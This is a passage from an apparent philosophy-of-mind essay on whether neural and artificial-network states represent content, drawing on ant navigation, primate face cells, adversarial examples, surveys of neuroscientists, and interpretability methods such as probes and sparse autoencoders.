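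Any state correlates with many things, so correlation alone leaves too many candidate contents. Shea chooses the correlation that plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task. A frog's state correlates with small dark things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small dark things are usually food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so the state represents a nutritious flying object.

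### An ant that misses its nest

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* keep track of the way home by path integration. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe how an ant uses the sky, the wind and the Earth's magnetic field to tell its direction, and its strides and the apparent movement of the ground to tell how far it has travelled. It combines direction and distance into a home vector, which it updates continually.

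Suppose an ant walks 30 m east and 40 m north of its nest and finds some food. If **s**₁, **s**₂ and so on are the steps it has taken, its home vector is:

**h** = −(**s**₁ + **s**₂ + …) = (−30, −40)

The ant should therefore go 30 m west and 40 m south, which is a straight run of 50 m. Before it sets off, an experimenter carries it 10 m further east, to (40, 40). The ant runs off its stored vector and stops at:

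(40, 40) + (−30, −40) = (10, 0)

It is now 10 m east of the nest.

Real animals behave much like this. *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks* describes beetles that carry food back to a burrow. When experimenters moved each beetle and its feeder 50 cm, the beetles set off parallel to their original path home. The point where they began to search shifted by about 93% of that distance when the move was sideways, and by about 89% when it was towards or away from the burrow.

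Ants can even run away from a nest right next to them. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, trained ants to visit a feeder 12 m from their nest. They let some of these ants run 2 m of the way home in a distant field, then released them half a metre downwind of their nest, in the plume of carbon dioxide that ants normally follow to the entrance. Over 90% ignored the plume and ran off along the remaining 10 m of their home vector. Among ants that had already run the whole vector, 97% followed the plume.

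A realist can explain the miss in the worked example by saying that the ant acts on a false representation. On this account, the ant's state represents the nest as 30 m west and 40 m south, but after the move the nest is 40 m west and 40 m south. The ant therefore ends up 10 m from the nest, which is the size of the error in its representation.

A deflationist can explain why the ant missed the nest by saying that its nervous system adds up its steps and reverses the sum. The resulting vector usually matches the direction and distance of the nest, because ants usually move only by walking. The experimenter broke this correlation by moving the ant without it taking any steps. The vector still controlled the run, so the ant stopped 10 m from the nest.

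The two explanations predict the same miss, and would do so for any other displacement. The ant added its steps correctly, so a miscalculation can't explain why it missed. The second explanation, the deflationist's, therefore has to mention that the vector usually matches the nest and didn't on this occasion. Egan can include this because she counts such environmental facts as part of the theory proper rather than the gloss.

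The second explanation therefore seems to leave out no fact about the ant's movements, only the claim that the ant's state was *wrong*. But one could also say that the state represents the walk the ant has taken, in which case the state is accurate even though the ant misses the nest. To explain the miss as misrepresentation, the realist must show that the state is about the nest rather than the walk.

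Voegeli and colleagues found a different kind of failure in ants walking in narrow channels. They trained ants to visit two feeders, then removed the first and tested whether the ants would search towards the second, 4.1 m away. The channels restricted the ants' view of the sky and so distorted their compass, by an amount that depended on the time of day. The searches peaked closer to the positions predicted from these known compass errors than to the feeder's true position. The ants' record of their walk was inaccurate, so their vector was wrong on either reading. The displacement experiments are more useful for choosing between the two readings because only one reading implies a mistake in those cases.

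Content alone also doesn't predict behaviour. Some of Spehr and colleagues' ants had run the full length of their home vector, failed to find the nest and started searching, which gave them a new 10 m vector pointing to where the nest should be. When the researchers put these ants in the nest's plume, 70% followed it inside. A vector that puts the nest 10 m away therefore has different effects on an ant heading home and one already searching. The researchers don't know whether ants have two vectors or use a single one differently. Either way, a realist has to describe how the ant uses the state as well as what the state represents.

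### Is the remaining dispute only about a word?

Shea argues that explanations in terms of content capture patterns that other explanations leave out. An ant can leave its nest by many routes and return from many places. If we described the sensory signals and muscle movements of each journey separately, we would miss that the journeys all end at the nest.

Egan agrees that this list would miss the pattern. But we can describe the pattern by saying that an inner state correlates with the nest's location and guides the ant there, without adding that the state represents that location.

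Shea anticipated this reply and thinks it "concedes everything we need", leaving only a dispute about the label "representation". If content just is the combination of task functions, internal processing and exploitable relations, then it explains whatever that combination explains, just as water puts out fires if H₂O does.

This is a good reply if the combination determines what the state represents, but Egan argues that it doesn't. In the frog's normal surroundings, the state objectively correlates with flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects, and the frog exploits all three correlations. She thinks the correlation with food seems more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients, so choosing it reflects our preference for explanations with fewer steps.

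Shea could answer that when the task is getting food, the state's correlation with food matters in a way that its correlation with darkness doesn't, whatever a theorist prefers. If small dark moving things had been inedible, snapping at them wouldn't have fed the frog's ancestors, and selection wouldn't have favoured the mechanism. If the ancestors' food had been pale but had still triggered the state, selection could have favoured the mechanism anyway.

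But Egan can still ask why we should start from that task. Neander says certain cells in a toad's brain represent a moving wormlike stimulus, and Egan thinks this suits the different task of describing what the cells respond to.

Both sides seem partly right. Once we have chosen what to explain, our preferences don't decide which correlation explains it. But different questions may give the same state different contents, whereas Shea wanted the system's own history to determine its content. In the ant's case, a biologist who asks how it gets home has reason to say that its vector represents the nest's location. A physiologist who asks how it adds up its steps may say that the vector represents the distance and direction it has walked, and on that description misrepresentation doesn't explain why the ant misses the nest.

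### Face cells

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to answer Egan while accepting her view that content belongs in a scientific explanation only if it is naturalistic and essential. By "essential" he means that scientists must use content to classify the states they posit, and that a change in content must change what the system does or how it does it. He argues that content meets both requirements in a study of monkeys' brains.

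In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao studied how cells in face-selective areas of the brain distinguish faces. They marked the positions of features such as the eyes and hairline on photographs of 200 faces. They then used principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features that account for most of the variation, to describe any face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the colour and texture of the skin. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, Chang and Tsao showed 2,000 faces to two macaques and recorded from 205 neurons.

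They found that each cell responds to a face according to a simple rule, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as:

*r* = **c** · **f** + *c*₀

Here *r* is the cell's response, **f** is the list of numbers describing the face, **c** is a list of weights particular to the cell, and *c*₀ is a constant. The dot product **c** · **f** multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. For example, a cell might have a weight of 2 for face width, 1 for eye height and 0 for everything else. A face one unit wider than average, with eyes two units lower, produces 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the cell responds just as it does to an average face. Changes in skin colour don't affect its response.

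Identifying a face therefore requires combining the responses of cells with different weights. Chang and Tsao used the responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with high accuracy, the faces the monkeys had seen.

Heemskerk points out that some of these cells mainly encode shape and others mainly encode appearance, yet all of them compute the same mathematical function, a dot product. He therefore concludes that the scientists must be classifying the cells by content.

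This argument seems to fail. Two cells with different weights compute different functions, just as doubling and tripling are different functions even though both are multiplication. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights. Researchers found them by observing how each cell responds to features of faces, and without those features we can learn nothing about face recognition from the weights. But Egan can include the correlations between cells and features in her theory proper without calling the features content.

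Heemskerk also uses a thought experiment to argue that a change in content would change the system. In the experiment, all faces become flat, like mannequins' faces, but each gives off its own sound, and the shape cells come to respond to the sound instead. The monkey would then either stop recognising faces or recognise them in a different way. This is true, but the brain would also be receiving and processing different inputs. To show that content makes the difference, Heemskerk would have to change the content while keeping the processing and correlations the same.

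His argument that content can be naturalistic is stronger. He proposes that a state represents only what earlier stages of the system can detect and later stages can decode. For example, a cell might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. Researchers could tell the colours apart from its firing, but the animal couldn't if every cell that receives its signals treated any rate above 50 as 50. This limit depends on the brain rather than on anyone's interests, and it rules out many contents that correlation alone would allow.

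Chang and Tsao haven't shown that their cells meet this condition, as Heemskerk acknowledges. They did the decoding themselves and suggested that the brain could do the same. Even if it does, what the cells represent may remain ambiguous. The monkeys looked at pictures on a screen, so the results are consistent with the cells representing either the shape of a face or the arrangement of features in an image. Heemskerk already treats the description "these cells represent faces" as a gloss. Egan could say the same about "shape" if it means the shape of a real face rather than a pattern in an image.

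A cell's weights may also change over time. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells first respond along an axis suited to telling faces from other objects, then switch to face-specific axes about 100 milliseconds after the picture appears. Heemskerk could assign different contents to early and late firing, but only if later stages of the brain treat them differently.

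### Images that fool classifiers

Facchin uses adversarial examples to argue that content is more than a gloss. Changing an image slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, can make a network misclassify it with high confidence, even though a person may see no difference.

Engineers know what these networks compute, since they built them to turn a list of numbers into probabilities for various labels. Facchin argues that if this knowledge were enough to explain the networks' behaviour, adversarial examples shouldn't have been surprising in 2013. He also points out that the same altered image often fools several networks in the same way, even if their weights and numbers of layers differ. The shared mistake therefore doesn't seem to depend on shared mathematical content.

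The surprise is weak evidence, because knowing that a network assigns probabilities to labels is very different from knowing what it will assign to every possible image. The shared mistakes are more interesting, and one of the explanations Facchin discusses also suggests the best deflationary answer. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do help to predict the labels but that tiny changes can disrupt. In a task with two labels, which we can write as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. It is useful if, for some positive number *ρ*:

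E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

This means that the feature's value agrees with the label on average. The feature is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change permitted. Many useful features aren't robust, and training a network only to predict labels does not discourage it from using them.

This would explain why different networks make the same mistakes, since networks that learned from similar images would pick up the same fragile correlations. Ilyas and colleagues supported the idea by altering images so that a network mislabelled them, then training a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, nearly all the training labels looked wrong. Yet the new network classified ordinary images well above chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

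A deflationist can count these correlations among the facts about a network's environment. Facchin doubts this, because adversarial examples transfer even between networks with different training sets. But in the 2013 experiments, the different training sets were samples from the same collection of images, so the networks could still have learned the same correlations.

Facchin replies that the definitions still rely on content, since people decide which changes are small and what counts as the right label. He also cites Zhou and Firestone, who found that people shown adversarial images could guess the machine's label more often than chance. They suggested that networks fail to distinguish things that look like something from things that appear to be it, as a plush toy may look like a tiger without appearing to be one. This describes the mistake in terms of content, but the guesses could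 also show that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns. And once someone has specified the permitted changes and the labels, it is a matter of fact which correlations survive. People's judgements help define the mistake but need not be part of its explanation.

### What evidence could settle it?

Experiments could settle some of this. To find out whether a monkey's brain uses the face code, researchers could change the cells' activity along one axis and see whether the monkey confuses the faces that the code predicts it will confuse. If they found no such effect, that would count against Heemskerk's example, however accurately researchers can decode faces from the cells' activity.

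Experiments could also show what a system's states have to match by its own standards, if they separate things that usually go together and track how the system corrects itself. Voegeli and colleagues describe experiments in which ants repeatedly walked to a feeder and then had to start home from a different place nearby. If an ant's vector represents the nest's location, one might expect repeated misses to correct it, whereas a vector that only records the walk would need no correction. The ants' behaviour fell between these two predictions. They changed the direction of their home vector but changed their outward vector to match, and even after dozens of trips they never learned to run straight home from the release point.

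If facts about processing, environment and history determine content, no experiment could show that content explains anything beyond the complete set of those facts. For a realist like Shea, the question is whether those facts determine a single accuracy condition. If one candidate condition best predicted both when a system fails and how it corrects itself, whichever of the system's capacities researchers studied, that would be good evidence for realism. If the best candidate changed with the capacity under study, Egan's view would fit the evidence better.

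## What neuroscientists mean by "representation"

Both realists and deflationists appeal to scientific practice. Orlandi describes realists as taking scientists' talk of representation to be literally true, and Egan thinks an account of content should fit the contents scientists assign. Both appeals depend on what scientists mean by "representation". If a neuroscientist says that a cell represents an edge and means only that the cell covaries with edges, her claim may be true, but it doesn't support realism about content.

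Neuroscientists seem to use "representation" in very different ways. *What are we talking about?*, a joint article by researchers who disagree about how to define the term, describes meanings ranging from a simple correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to an offline model of the world.

### A survey of researchers

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed researchers to study how they use the word "representation". They described fictional experiments and asked which words applied, rather than asking for definitions. They sent 14,338 emails and also advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After some exclusions, they analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

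Each respondent read four scenarios in which researchers recorded the brain's response to pictures, such as photographs of faces. The respondent then rated six descriptions of the brain activity on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Three descriptions implied content: the activity represents the stimulus, is about it, or identifies it. Two were causal: the activity responds to the stimulus or processes it. The sixth was that the activity carries information about the stimulus.

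In three scenarios, different respondents read different versions. The fourth had only one version.

| Scenario | Result for "represents" or "misrepresents" |
|---|---|
| The response comes from a single neuron, or from a whole brain area | No detectable difference |
| The area responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" if it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect for neuroscientists |
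| The area's activity only correlates with faces, or the area also belongs to a larger network | No detectable difference |
| An area that responds to faces responds once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say "misrepresents" |

A large majority of respondents said that cognition involves representations. But on average, neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity in the scenarios represented its stimulus. They gave much higher ratings to the causal descriptions and to "carries information". Their ratings of "represents" clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between agreement and disagreement.

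In their Brains Blog precis of the article, Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear and confused. They call it unclear because researchers who use the word aren't committed to much about what a representation must be like, such as how large it is or whether it has a function. They call it confused because researchers don't distinguish representations from natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire and can't misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a town.

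### Uncertain about the word or about the brain?

Respondents might choose the middle of the scale because the concept is vague, or because a short description of one experiment doesn't give them enough evidence to apply it. A doctor with a clear concept of pneumonia, for example, might neither agree nor disagree that a patient has it if she knows only that he is coughing. But if respondents had wanted more evidence, we might expect them to agree more readily after learning that the area belonged to a larger network. Favela and Machery found no sign of this for "represents", although the information may have slightly affected the ratings of all six descriptions taken together.

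However, an area's membership of a network is weak evidence of use, because the rest of the network might use the area's activity for something unrelated to faces. It would have been a stronger test to tell some respondents that people stop recognising faces when researchers silence the area.

The result about misrepresentation has a similar problem. A commenter on the precis suggested that scientists may need to know a lot about what a brain area does before they say it has misrepresented something. Favela and Machery admitted that their data can't exclude this explanation, though they noted that the area in the scenario is well known for processing faces. The scenario, as they describe it, also doesn't specify whether the viewer mistook the house for a face. A single response that affects nothing else could just be noise, even if the area does represent faces.

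The agreement that cognition involves representations may not be very informative either. Inman Harvey, another commenter, observed that some researchers use representations to explain cognition, while others think a theory of cognition has to explain representations. Both groups can agree that cognition involves them. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, finds it odd to call the wide use of a word "mainstream representationalism" when nobody is sure what its users are committed to. Favela and Machery answer in *Reply to Ben Baker* that this is what they wanted to show: researchers consider representations important without really knowing what the word means.

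The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that calling something a representation doesn't commit a neuroscientist to thick content. It is weaker evidence that neuroscientists reject thick content, or that they would refuse to recognise an error in a more detailed case.

### Should neuroscientists drop the word?

Favela and Machery considered reforming the concept or eliminating it. In a 2025 follow-up, they gave more attention to a third option, asking whether the imprecision is useful. They compared "representation" with "gene", whose loose meaning may help molecular and behavioural biologists talk to each other. They don't entirely agree about what to do. In a podcast hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela said he would prefer to get rid of the word, while Machery was interested in why such concepts survive.

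In a published reply to the follow-up, the neuroscientist John Krakauer says he thinks this looseness does harm. He does not doubt that people have mental representations, since neurological disease can take away the abilities that depend on them. But he thinks neuroscientists also use the word for mere correlations, which makes it seem that they have begun to explain those abilities. He points out that researchers rarely say that a muscle spindle, a sensor involved in the stretch reflex, represents the position of a muscle, but they call the same kind of correlation a representation when they find it in the prefrontal cortex during a more cognitive task. Machery noted that one could test this claim by analysing the wording of published papers.

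Rosa Cao, who also replied, sees no harm in different groups using "representation" differently, as long as nobody switches meanings within an argument. A philosopher might make that switch by citing neural representations, in the sense of correlations, as proof that people have thoughts with content.

Egan, the third respondent, thinks neuroscientists have a causal or informational notion in mind, and say "represents" to connect their findings with capacities such as grasping a cup without knocking it over. Machery objected that people who meant "represents" causally should have rated it like the causal descriptions, and they didn't. This is a good objection to the claim that "represents" is a synonym for causal terms, but it doesn't show that Egan is wrong about the word's purpose. On her view, there must be a capacity for a content description to explain. The sample scenario that Favela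 and Machery print describes people looking at pictures of faces and houses, and mentions no task at which they could succeed or fail.

Machery also argued that some neuroscientists assess accuracy. In a Bayesian model of a visual illusion, for example, the visual system combines uncertain evidence in the best available way, so a particular step can be classified as accurate or inaccurate. Egan replied that explaining why a process usually succeeds is different from calling its states true or false. The models Machery describes seem to be better evidence for thick content than the survey answers, because they involve comparing an inner estimate with the thing estimated. But Egan can still treat the estimate as a number that the theorist assigns to a physical state.

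In a 2023 commentary on the survey, Andrew Richmond questions the assumption that a scientific concept has to sort things into those that fall under it and those that don't. Engineers use fluid mechanics to model traffic, and nobody would test its value there by asking them whether traffic is a fluid. The concept of a fluid gives them equations and ways of thinking that work for traffic too. Similarly, "representation" might help neuroscientists build models even if they can't say which brain states are representations. Richmond recommends studying what people can predict or generalise after describing something in representational terms.

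This is a good reply to anyone who would eliminate the concept because of the survey, but it doesn't help realists much. Traffic isn't literally a fluid, so if neuroscientists use "representation" as engineers use "fluid" for traffic, their success with the word gives no reason to think that brain states literally have content. Richmond says he is only explaining what one would have to find out before giving up the concept, not defending it.

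In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa think the ambiguity is unavoidable for now. Neuroscientists want neural representations to help explain capacities such as perception and memory, but they don't yet know what a successful explanation will look like. It might involve single neurons, the dynamics of whole networks or something else. A precise definition could therefore exclude properties that turn out to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa still object to some uses of the word, such as using it only for professional advantage.

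One example suggests that neuroscientists already mean more than covariance by "representation". If you press on your closed eye, you may see patches of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists nevertheless say that these cells represent light, because their response to light is what matters for vision. The example illustrates critics' objection to the informational theory, since the cells covary with both light and pressure. It may also be a case of misrepresentation, since there is no light where you seem to see it. But the example is compatible with Egan's view, because she would say that scientists choose light as what the cells represent because they are interested in vision.

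A commenter on their post objects that more data can't remove the ambiguity, because no number of correlations can settle what a brain state means. That is probably true of correlations, but neuroscientists can also intervene on the brain, and such experiments can at least show whether the brain uses a state.

### Why decoding doesn't show use

Many claims about neural representation are based on decoding. In a typical experiment, people look at stripes tilted to the left or right while a scanner measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. With 100 voxels, each measurement is a point in a 100-dimensional space. Researchers train a classifier on some of the measurements to find a boundary between the points for left and right, then test the classifier on the rest. If the classifier does better than chance, the activity carries information about the tilt. Machine-learning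 researchers use probes on artificial networks in much the same way.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against the decoder's dictum, the principle that decoding information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They assume only that a representation carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information. Decoding is poor evidence even for this, because a classifier may use differences in the activity that the brain does not use.

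The tilt experiment is a good example because neuroscientists already know a lot about how the primary visual cortex, V1, encodes orientation. They still don't know why a classifier can decode orientation from scans of V1. The voxels seem too coarse to separate the columns of cells that respond most strongly to different orientations. The classifier might be picking up on a slightly uneven mixture of columns in each voxel, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the picture.

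Decoding can also make the wrong area look more important. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in one study a classifier identified motion correctly 86% of the time from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Failure to decode can mislead too. Julien Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in monkeys' brains, although single-cell recordings show that these areas strongly encode it.

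Researchers often restrict themselves to linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the inputs. A single neuron could plausibly do something similar, so the restriction seems to limit the classifier to information the brain could read. Ritchie and colleagues object that a linear classifier can still find a weighted sum that no neuron computes.

Comparing decoding with behaviour helps show whether the brain uses the decoded information. In a study by Mark Williams and colleagues, people judged shapes, and researchers could decode the type of shape from two brain regions. In one, the lateral occipital cortex, they could do so only on trials where the person answered correctly. This suggests that the person's judgement depended on the information there rather than in the other region. But Ritchie and colleagues don't think predicting behaviour is enough, because the information in an area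 can correlate with behaviour even if the brain can't use it until later areas have converted it into another form.

They recommend using the structure of the activity to predict behaviour through a psychological model. For instance, if people decide whether something is an animal by comparing it with a boundary, they should respond faster to things far from it. Two studies found this pattern using distances measured in brain activity. This is more convincing than decoding alone because it relates the arrangement of the activity to how people decide. Still, an area that merely copied activity from the area responsible for the decision might show the same pattern.

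### Four dimensions of evidence

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) think neuroscientists implicitly agree about which findings support a claim of representation. They distinguish four dimensions, using the example of someone who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, *s*, is whether an apple is ripe, *r* is the neural response, and *n* is another feature, such as the colour of the packaging.

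They define the first three with information theory. The entropy H(*x*) measures how uncertain one is about *x* before observing it. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. H(*s* | *r*) is the average uncertainty about *s* that remains after observing *r*. The mutual information I(*s*; *r*) is the reduction in uncertainty, H(*s*) − H(*s* | *r*).

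A response is sensitive to a feature if one can work out the feature from the response:

sensitivity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*s*)

It is specific to the feature if the feature accounts for most of the variation in the response:

specificity = I(*s*; *r*) / H(*r*)

It is invariant to another feature if that feature makes no further difference to the response once *s* is fixed:

invariance = 1 − I(*n*; *r* | *s*) / H(*r* | *s*)

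Suppose half the apples are ripe, so that H(*s*) is one bit. The response takes one of four equally likely patterns, A, B, C and D, so H(*r*) is two bits. A and B occur only for ripe apples, and C and D only for unripe ones. Anyone who knows the pattern knows whether the apple is ripe, so I(*s*; *r*) is one bit. The sensitivity is 1/1 = 1, but the specificity is 1/2, because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness.

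Invariance helps to explain the other half. If red packaging always produces A or C and green packaging always produces B or D, the packaging accounts for all of the remaining bit, and invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0. If the choice between A and B, or between C and D, is random, the packaging accounts for none of it, and invariance is 1. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

Decoding mainly measures sensitivity. As Pohl and colleagues point out, a classifier's performance gives only a lower limit on sensitivity, since a better classifier might find more information. This is one reason not to conclude from a comparison of classifiers that V1 carries more information about motion than V5/MT+. Even an exact measurement of sensitivity would be a bad guide to representation. Processing can't add information about the outside world, so no later stage of the visual pathway can carry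 more information about a face than the retina passes on. Neuroscientists say later areas represent faces because those areas are more specific to faces and more invariant to things like lighting.

The fourth dimension is functionality, which means that the brain uses the information in the response. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for it, because use is causal and correlations can't establish it. The best evidence comes from changing the response directly. When Daniel Salzman and colleagues stimulated cells that respond most strongly to a certain direction of motion, monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction.

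Similar experiments have tested whether the rat's inner map guides its behaviour. In one, researchers stimulated place cells for a location where a rat had found a reward, and the rat behaved as if it were there. In another, researchers gave sleeping rats a rewarding stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired, and after waking the rats headed for the corresponding place. These results give much stronger evidence that the rat uses its map than recordings of place-cell sequences before a journey do, but they don't show that it uses the whole pattern of relations among its place cells.

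Pohl and colleagues' account of good evidence requires more than the thin sense of "representation" does, since it includes use. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which information about function made no detectable difference to ratings of "represents". But Pohl and colleagues also think strong evidence usually comes from many studies together, so a respondent who shared their standards could reasonably have stayed near the middle of the scale after reading about just one.

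### Do the four dimensions add up to thick representation?

Pohl and colleagues say that their framework isn't meant to settle what a representation is. It covers an important part of the thick sense, because a state that scores well on all four dimensions carries information about something and affects behaviour by doing so. However, the framework doesn't include an accuracy condition.

Suppose a person's response has two patterns, "high" and "low", and "high" occurs for 90% of ripe apples and 10% of unripe ones. If half the apples are ripe, the sensitivity is about 0.53. Now swap the patterns, so that "high" occurs for 10% of ripe apples and 90% of unripe ones. The sensitivity is still about 0.53, because the response carries just as much information about the apple. If "high" makes the person eat the apple, she mostly eats ripe apples in the first case and unripe ones in the second. Stimulating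 the response would change her behaviour in both cases, so it is functional in both. We would probably say that she is usually right about ripeness in the first case and usually wrong in the second, but the four dimensions don't distinguish the two cases.

Pohl and colleagues accept that representations can be inaccurate. Someone who knows little about trees may often mistakenly represent a tree as a beech, which lowers the sensitivity of her response to the species. Random noise would lower it too, so low sensitivity alone doesn't show that she is misrepresenting the tree. Pohl and colleagues suggest adding a model of the neural code that specifies which value of the feature each pattern represents. But correlations alone don't provide a reason to prefer a code in which "high" means *ripe* to the reverse.

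The obvious reason is that the response is there to help the person eat ripe apples, which is a "function" in a different sense. Favela and Machery distinguish what a part contributes to a larger system from the function that explains why the part exists, perhaps through natural selection. Pohl and colleagues' functionality is closer to the first, while teleosemantics and Shea's theory need something like the second.

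Ramsey's firing pin can meet all four dimensions. The pin nearly always moves when someone pulls the trigger, and rarely moves otherwise, so it is both sensitive and specific to the trigger. If its occasional failures have nothing to do with the weather, it is invariant to the weather. And if you block the pin, the gun won't fire. Pohl and colleagues could exclude the pin by requiring that information be available to cognitive processes, as Rupert does in his account of detectors, but this wouldn't explain what makes a brain state right or wrong.

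The measures also don't settle which content a state has. Pohl and colleagues stress that the results depend on which features researchers include. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, a response to redness may look like a response to ripeness, so the experimenter should add some apples that stay green when ripe. The same method applied to the frog would favour *small dark moving thing* over *frog food*, because a pellet and a fly that look alike to the frog produce the same response. But the pattern of light on the frog's retina would fit the response even better. Researchers avoid that answer by considering only features of the environment. This is sensible if they want to know how the frog deals with its surroundings, but they make that choice before they measure anything.

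Salzman's experiment comes closest to a case of error. If the monkey was trained with rewards for reporting the real direction of the dots, its report after the stimulation could be wrong by the standard its training set. A realist can say that the stimulated cells misrepresented the motion, but Egan can attribute the wrong answer to a broken correlation, as with the displaced ant.

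## What remains of claims about what network features represent

Machine-learning researchers can record every activation in a network, change any of them, and run the same input again as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. They usually call what they find "features", and say, for example, that a language model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently. Sometimes a feature is part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in its activation space. Sometimes it is a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The part of the network is a vehicle, and the property is at most its content. Someone who says that a model "has a bridge feature" may mean only that some direction is active when the text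 mentions bridges, or that the model represents bridges.

### How a feature gets its label

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations, much as a decoder reads it from a brain scan. For example, a probe can read the state of a particular board square from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that informational theories explain why such results matter. If representing the world is a matter of carrying information about it, language models face no special barrier to representing it.

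Like a decoder's performance, a probe's sets only a lower limit on how much information the activations carry. If *Z* is the property, *h* is the activation vector and *L* is the probe's expected loss on new inputs, then:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − *L*

The loss here is cross-entropy, which is high when the probe assigns low probabilities to the true labels. Suppose half the sentences in a set have plural subjects, so that H(*Z*) is one bit. If the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural. This is representation only in the thin sense, since the rest of the network may not use this information.

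A probe can find only a property that someone has thought to look for. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features without choosing the properties in advance. Examining single neurons isn't enough, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One common explanation is that a network has more features than neurons, so it encodes each feature as a direction involving many neurons.

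A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few ingredients. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to reconstruct *x* from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and the decoder gives it a direction in the original activation space. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gives the standard loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

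E[ ‖*x* − *f*_dec(*f*_enc(*x*))‖² + λ‖*f*_enc(*x*)‖₁ ]

Here *f*_enc is the encoder, *f*_dec is the decoder, and E is the average over many activations. The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in the list, and λ sets how much that sum counts toward the loss. If λ is 0.1, activating one more feature with a value of 1 adds 0.1 to the second term, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.1. Some autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest entries.

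This loss has no term for bridges, sentiment or the network's answers. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common. The label is therefore a guess about what the feature covaries with, and with tens of thousands of features, almost any property will match some of them by chance.

Enkhbayar tried to filter out such matches in a small language model. He compared 512 of its most active features with artificial copies that had similar correlations among themselves but no connection of their own to the sentiment of film reviews. Only 129 features passed the test. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow, since a good feature for the past tense would also fail a test for sentiment.

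To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers intervene on it. They can steer the network by replacing an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α is the steering strength. They can also ablate the direction by removing the part of *h* that lies along it. If the output changes as expected, the direction has a causal role that a probe can't reveal. But steering alone doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction, because strong steering might have effects that the network's own activity never produces.

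### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, made one of the first attempts to turn philosophers' conditions on representation into tests for language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform a task.
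- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe is enough to show that a network carries information about a property. Testing whether the network uses this information is harder because nobody knows how the later layers decode it. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. Harding proposes that researchers consider every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the later layers, and look for an intervention that makes all of these probes less certain about the property while leaving other information intact. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information.

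Harding's example is the language model BERT, which fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." Suppose BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" because it represents "man" as singular. Removing the information about number from its activations should then make the two verbs about equally likely. But the same activations may also carry information about which noun goes with the verb. An intervention that damaged this information too could have the same effect for a different reason.

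To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it processes "waltzes" as a verb. An activation misrepresents a word if it leads later layers to process the word as having a property it lacks. Harding proposes further interventions, *modify* and *correct*, to test for this.

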